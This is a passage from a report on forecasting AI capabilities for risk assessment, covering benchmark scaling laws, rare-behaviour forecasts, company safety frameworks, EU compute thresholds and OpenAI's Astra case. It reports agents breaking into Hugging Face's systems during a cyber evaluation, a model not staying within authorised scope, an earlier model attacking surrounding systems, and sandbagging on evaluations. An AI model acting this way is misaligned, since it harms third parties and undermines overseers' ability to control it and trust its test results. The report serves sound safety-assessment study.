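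They chose this method after testing six methods on 38 models and six general benchmarks, always fitting to older models and predicting the performance of newer ones. The table gives the errors for frontier models in percentage points, measured as root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight.

| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
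| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined score on other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The combined score, which follows Ruan and colleagues' method, was the most accurate intermediate step, but the team chose Elo because nearly every frontier model had a rating. An error of 9.5 points is large compared with the errors of the model ladder or the direct law, and it may understate the error for agents. None of the six benchmarks in the comparison tested agents, there were few frontier models, and some test periods lasted only two months.

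For agents, the score also depends heavily on the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired about 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold used by Pimpale and colleagues, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold. The team therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, one from 17 models tested with the simple scaffold and one that also included the best published results.

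| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best published scaffolds | High score and expected date | 95% interval for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The dates for the first two benchmarks assume the best scaffolds. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts. The RE-Bench forecast uses results from only eight models, which explains much of its eight-year interval. For SWE-bench Verified, the study's introduction gives slightly different forecasts of 55% and 85%.

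The method predicts how well the best model available at a given time will perform, so it can't help a developer choose N, D or a data filter. It would give the same Cybench forecast for two models released on the same day, even if only one was trained on text about hacking.

### Checking the forecast for SWE-bench Verified

Faults in SWE-bench Verified complicate any comparison with the forecast. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions, and frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. The Decoder covered the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, and Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

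The audit gives a rough, indirect check on the lower forecast. If models could usually solve the other 362 problems, they were scoring above 70%, well over the 54% forecast for a simple scaffold. But a fair test would use the same scaffold, with its limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens per problem. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out reasoning models, which do much more computation before answering.

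The higher forecast is difficult to check even with an exact score. The audit implies that at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no model could pass those by ability alone, the highest possible score without memorization would be about 84%, below the forecast of 87%. Some correct solutions may still pass a faulty test, so the true maximum could be higher. A model could also pass a faulty problem by remembering the published solution.

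A score of 87% would therefore only weakly support the forecast of coding ability, and a score of 80% would only weakly count against it. Pimpale and colleagues' curve could approach 100% on this benchmark, so it did not allow for a maximum score below 100%. To test the forecast properly, a researcher would have to remove the faulty and leaked problems, rescore the original 17 models on the rest, refit the curve and compare its new prediction with later models' scores.

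### From a small test to the riskiest query

A forecast of average scores leaves out the rare successes that matter for misuse. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test of an existing model to estimate the worst result over many more queries.

Researchers measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that never produces the behaviour in a small test may still have a one in 100,000 chance of doing so. They can often calculate this chance from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of a particular harmful answer. It is informative even when the test produces no harmful answers, much as task loss is for a small model that solves no problems.

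Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it approximately follows this law:

−log p(n) = K / n^v

The team estimates the constants K and v from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the small test, because the riskiest queries can behave quite differently from typical ones. The formula's form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. The Apple team's direct law has the same form, with compute in place of the number of queries.

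In the illustration below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries, and the rest come from the law. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by 0.75.

| Number of queries (n) | −log p(n) | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 5.4% |

The worst of a million similar queries would produce the harmful answer about once in every 18 attempts, but a developer who saw only the small test might conclude that the model almost never gives it.

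The main experiments covered requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. The team had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance and tested two Claude models and their base versions. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%.

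Some misses were much larger, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the queries. Overestimating is safer, since an underestimate could lead a developer to release a model that needs more safeguards.

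The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Real attackers learn from failed attempts and share prompts that work, which could make the risk higher than the forecast. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one harmful answer or keyword, but a model can phrase the same instructions in many ways.

A developer can use small models to predict general performance before training, then use Jones and colleagues' method on the finished model before release, since that method needs a trained model to query. To forecast the riskiest query before training, the developer would also have to predict K and v for the planned model. The developer could measure K and v on a series of smaller models, all trained with the planned data filter, to see whether both values change regularly enough with N and D to extrapolate.

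## How forecasts enter risk assessment before release

A developer can use a forecast of dangerous capability to decide when to test a model and when to start building safeguards. It could also treat a low forecast as evidence that the planned model will be safe. Company policies and European rules mainly cover the first use. They require testing in detail but require little forecasting of what a model will be able to do, and they don't set a standard for how accurate forecasts must be.

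### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. Models at the High threshold need safeguards before release, and models at the Critical threshold also need them during development. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for the Critical level, and the framework requires it to halt further development of any model that reaches that level until it specifies them.

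A model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical needs the same extra safeguards during development as one that already has. If a model looks likely to cross either threshold, OpenAI starts work on the safeguards before any formal decision. When OpenAI forecasts a severe risk during development, it also applies the framework to a checkpoint from the unfinished run.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't require a forecast before each training run, and it specifies no forecasting method or acceptable error. Forecasting has been one of its purposes since at least 2023, according to AGORA's summary of that year's version, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

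Before deployment, every covered model goes through automated tests with warning scores that OpenAI has set in advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for a deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. A frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally must go through these tests even if its forecast is low. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound, because the same model may later perform better with improved tools and prompts.

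### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's earlier policy depended more on prediction. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Keeping the training part of that commitment requires some forecast, because the developer has to judge a model's capabilities before it exists.

The first version of the policy, from 2023, also mentioned a sixfold scaling buffer: a warning test should trigger early enough to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale before a model became dangerous. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer. It could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic judged the risk to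 be minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

A factor of six is a short extrapolation. The Apple team's direct law was accurate over about that range, but on benchmarks where the small models already beat chance. On tests of dangerous capabilities, small models often score no better than chance.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Its main sections don't require Anthropic to forecast a model's capabilities before training. Instead, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with test results and an assessment of the remaining risk. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of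 certain kinds.

One of the policy's thresholds does use a forecast. Anthropic counts AI research as dangerously automated if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, and if automation is a plausible cause. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and three times better algorithms, for a ninefold gain. Double that rate would mean two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. To apply this rule, Anthropic must estimate how fast capabilities would have improved without the automation, and an error in that baseline could lead it to miss a real acceleration or see one that isn't there.

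Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Anthropic's policy lets the company pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 30 November 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

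In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In the February 2025 revision, the company sets alert thresholds for early-warning tests so that a model triggers an alert if it might reach a dangerous level before the next round. Choosing a threshold requires an implicit forecast of how much a model could improve between two tests. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the threshold.

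### The EU's compute threshold and Code of Practice

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", a class presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter reaches that threshold at about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. Training Llama 3.1 took nearly four times as much compute.

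A developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once the model meets this condition or the developer knows that it will. The duty can therefore begin before training. Developers plan N and D in advance, so they can estimate compute far more confidently than any task score. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects them to make that estimate before the main pre-training run.

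A model above the compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that, exceptionally, it does not. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and benchmark results.

The clearest duty to forecast is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers that sign the Code define risk tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. The Code also lists forecasts of computing use, algorithmic efficiency and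 data availability among the sources for assessing risk.

These forecasts cover a company's whole line of models. A developer could meet the duty by surveying experts, without fitting a scaling law or predicting any particular model's score. The Code separately requires evaluations of the models themselves and a safety margin that allows for errors in the assessment and for later improvements.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the framework the company keeps under the Code, and it also covers California's law on frontier AI. It defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. It describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but doesn't estimate when models will reach them. OpenAI may still have made these estimates and included them in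 the fuller document that signatories give the EU's AI Office.

### What a compute threshold misses

Compute is easy to count, but it doesn't measure what a model learns. Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. This takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the model learns as much from each token as it would from 1.6 ordinary tokens, the effective data is 24 trillion tokens. Training the same model on 24 trillion ordinary tokens would produce similar capabilities but use 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold.

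The Act counts compute spent on fine-tuning and on generating synthetic data for the model. This count doesn't reflect improvements from methods that use no extra compute, such as the more precise arithmetic in Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement-learning recipe. Adding tools after training can also raise a score without further training.

A threshold can also impose duties out of proportion to the risk, for example when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model on poor data or for a narrow purpose. This error mostly leads to extra paperwork and testing, and the developer has a way to contest it.

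Compute therefore works best as an early filter for deciding which models need attention. The Preparedness Framework has no fixed compute threshold, and it covers distilled models (those trained on the outputs of larger models) if their capabilities rise unexpectedly. The weakness is that somebody has to notice the rise, whereas a regulator can check a compute figure against a company's records.

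### An illustrative decision

In a hypothetical example, a developer plans to train a model on 2 trillion tokens and has a test in which each task is to break into an isolated computer network. The developer decides that a released system able to solve 60% of the tasks would need the developer's strongest safeguards.

The developer trains small models on the planned data and fits the direct law, −log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β. For the planned model, the model-size term is 0.35 and the data term is 0.60, so the forecast score is e^(−0.95), or 39%. Post-training and tools added 10 points to the developer's last model, which makes the forecast for the released system 49%. Nine out of ten earlier forecasts were within 9 points of the result, so the likely range is 40% to 58%.

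The exponents are 0.35 for model size and 0.30 for data. Multiplying each term by its exponent gives 0.12 for model size and 0.18 for data, so the model is data-limited on this test. Then a better dataset becomes available, in which each token improves the model as much as two of the old ones. The data term falls to 0.49 and the base model's forecast rises to 43%.

| | Original data | Better data |
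|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the base model | 39% | 43% |
| Forecast for the released system | 49% | 53% |
| Likely range | 40% to 58% | 44% to 62% |
| Chance of reaching 60% | 2% | 11% |
| Strongest safeguards | Design now, build if a test gives cause | Build and test before training starts |
| First full test | Halfway through training | A quarter of the way through |
| Stop and review if the base model scores | 45% | 45% |

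The probabilities assume that forecast errors follow a bell curve. The first test moves earlier because the model should reach 34% a quarter of the way through training on the better data, compared with halfway through on the original data. By the halfway point on the better data, the model should score 39%, the final score under the old plan.

The stopping point of 45% leaves room for a 10-point gain from post-training, plus another 5 points in case the gain is larger than last time. The developer should also stop if any test score is more than 9 points above the forecast for that stage, since the forecast would then be unreliable for the rest of the run. Before each test, the developer should briefly train a copy of the model while lowering the learning rate, as Bhagia and colleagues did, so that the unfinished model doesn't score too low.

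How much the plan has to change depends on whether data is the limit. If the two terms were swapped, with 0.60 for model size and 0.35 for data, the first forecast would still be 39%, but the better dataset would add fewer than 3 points and raise the chance of reaching 60% to only about 6%. A new dataset is therefore most likely to overturn the risk assessment of a data-limited model. The model's N, D and compute would all stay the same, so switching datasets would make no difference under a rule based on compute.

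The plan depends heavily on the range of 9 points. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts had a typical error of 9.5 points, which implies a 90% range of about 16 points either way. With errors that large, the chance of reaching 60% would be 12% with the original data and 24% with the better data. The developer would then have reason to build the strongest safeguards under either plan. It should also train new small models on the better dataset, because the factor of two is only an estimate and Ardalani and colleagues found that changing the dataset can alter the exponents.

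### The GPT-6 Astra record

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the first model that the company has designated as Critical in cybersecurity. The public record contains one earlier prediction, about the lower High threshold. In December 2025, *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), a short item for Bloomberg Government, reported that the company was planning as though new models could reach that level. Two months later, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The prediction was a planning assumption, with no published score or error range.

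The first public warning of Critical capability came from tests. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stronger security controls and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

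Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold. The causes included a separate July incident, not involving Astra, in which OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

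OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) made the Critical designation and described the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released Astra on 3 September.

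None of these statements mentions a forecast of Astra's cyber capability from before its training, though OpenAI may have made one without publishing it. Under OpenAI's framework, a model forecast to reach Critical needs extra safeguards during development, but in August the company had to pause Astra work that lacked the stronger controls. This suggests that OpenAI either had not forecast Critical capability or had not yet put the safeguards in place for all of its work. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, it still described a revision as forthcoming.

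In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped a planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In November, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back, and gave this as an example of what it does when it needs more time to meet its safety standards (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

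Scaling laws for task scores predict what a model can do, but not whether it will respect limits on its actions. The recent trend in that behavior would have been misleading. In one set of tests on hard or impossible hacking tasks, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Anyone who extended that improvement to GPT-6.1 would probably have expected it to behave well. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release.

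### How much weight a forecast can bear

The main argument for relying on forecasts is that safeguards take time and money to build. OpenAI spent weeks isolating its research systems, and it estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the compute used to run it. A developer that expects to need such measures can budget for them before training and avoid stopping halfway. Waiting for a finished model can also be too late, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation. If a test can cause harm, the developer needs some estimate of the model's abilities beforehand to decide how securely to run the test.

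A forecast can also help show whether a test understates a model's ability. The Preparedness Framework lists sandbagging, where a model does worse in an evaluation than it would in real use, among the risks that OpenAI is researching. Suppose a forecast based on small models that cannot recognise a test is 50% for a large model, but the large model scores 25%. The forecast may be wrong, but the gap is a good reason to look for weak prompting or deliberate underperformance before accepting the lower score.

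Tests of finished models also require judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, but reported that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Forecasts can be wrong, which is a reason to use them only to decide when to test. The most accurate ones cover ordinary benchmarks, short extrapolations and base models, while a risk assessment concerns rare abilities in a post-trained system with tools. A forecast that is too low is also more harmful than one that is too high, because it could leave a dangerous model in training without adequate security, while a high one leads to some unnecessary tests and delay. A developer under commercial pressure has an incentive to accept a low forecast, and outsiders can rarely repeat the small runs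 behind it.

Both arguments are compatible with a rule under which a high forecast would bring tests and safeguards forward, but a low one would never cancel a test or lower the security for it. The developer would get early warning, and a missed warning would do less damage because testing would continue on a fixed schedule.

The case for giving forecasts more weight would be stronger if developers recorded them before training, with error ranges, and published them next to the results. Ruan and colleagues did this with their equations for general benchmarks. Without a similar record for Astra, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether small models would have given a useful warning, or how early.
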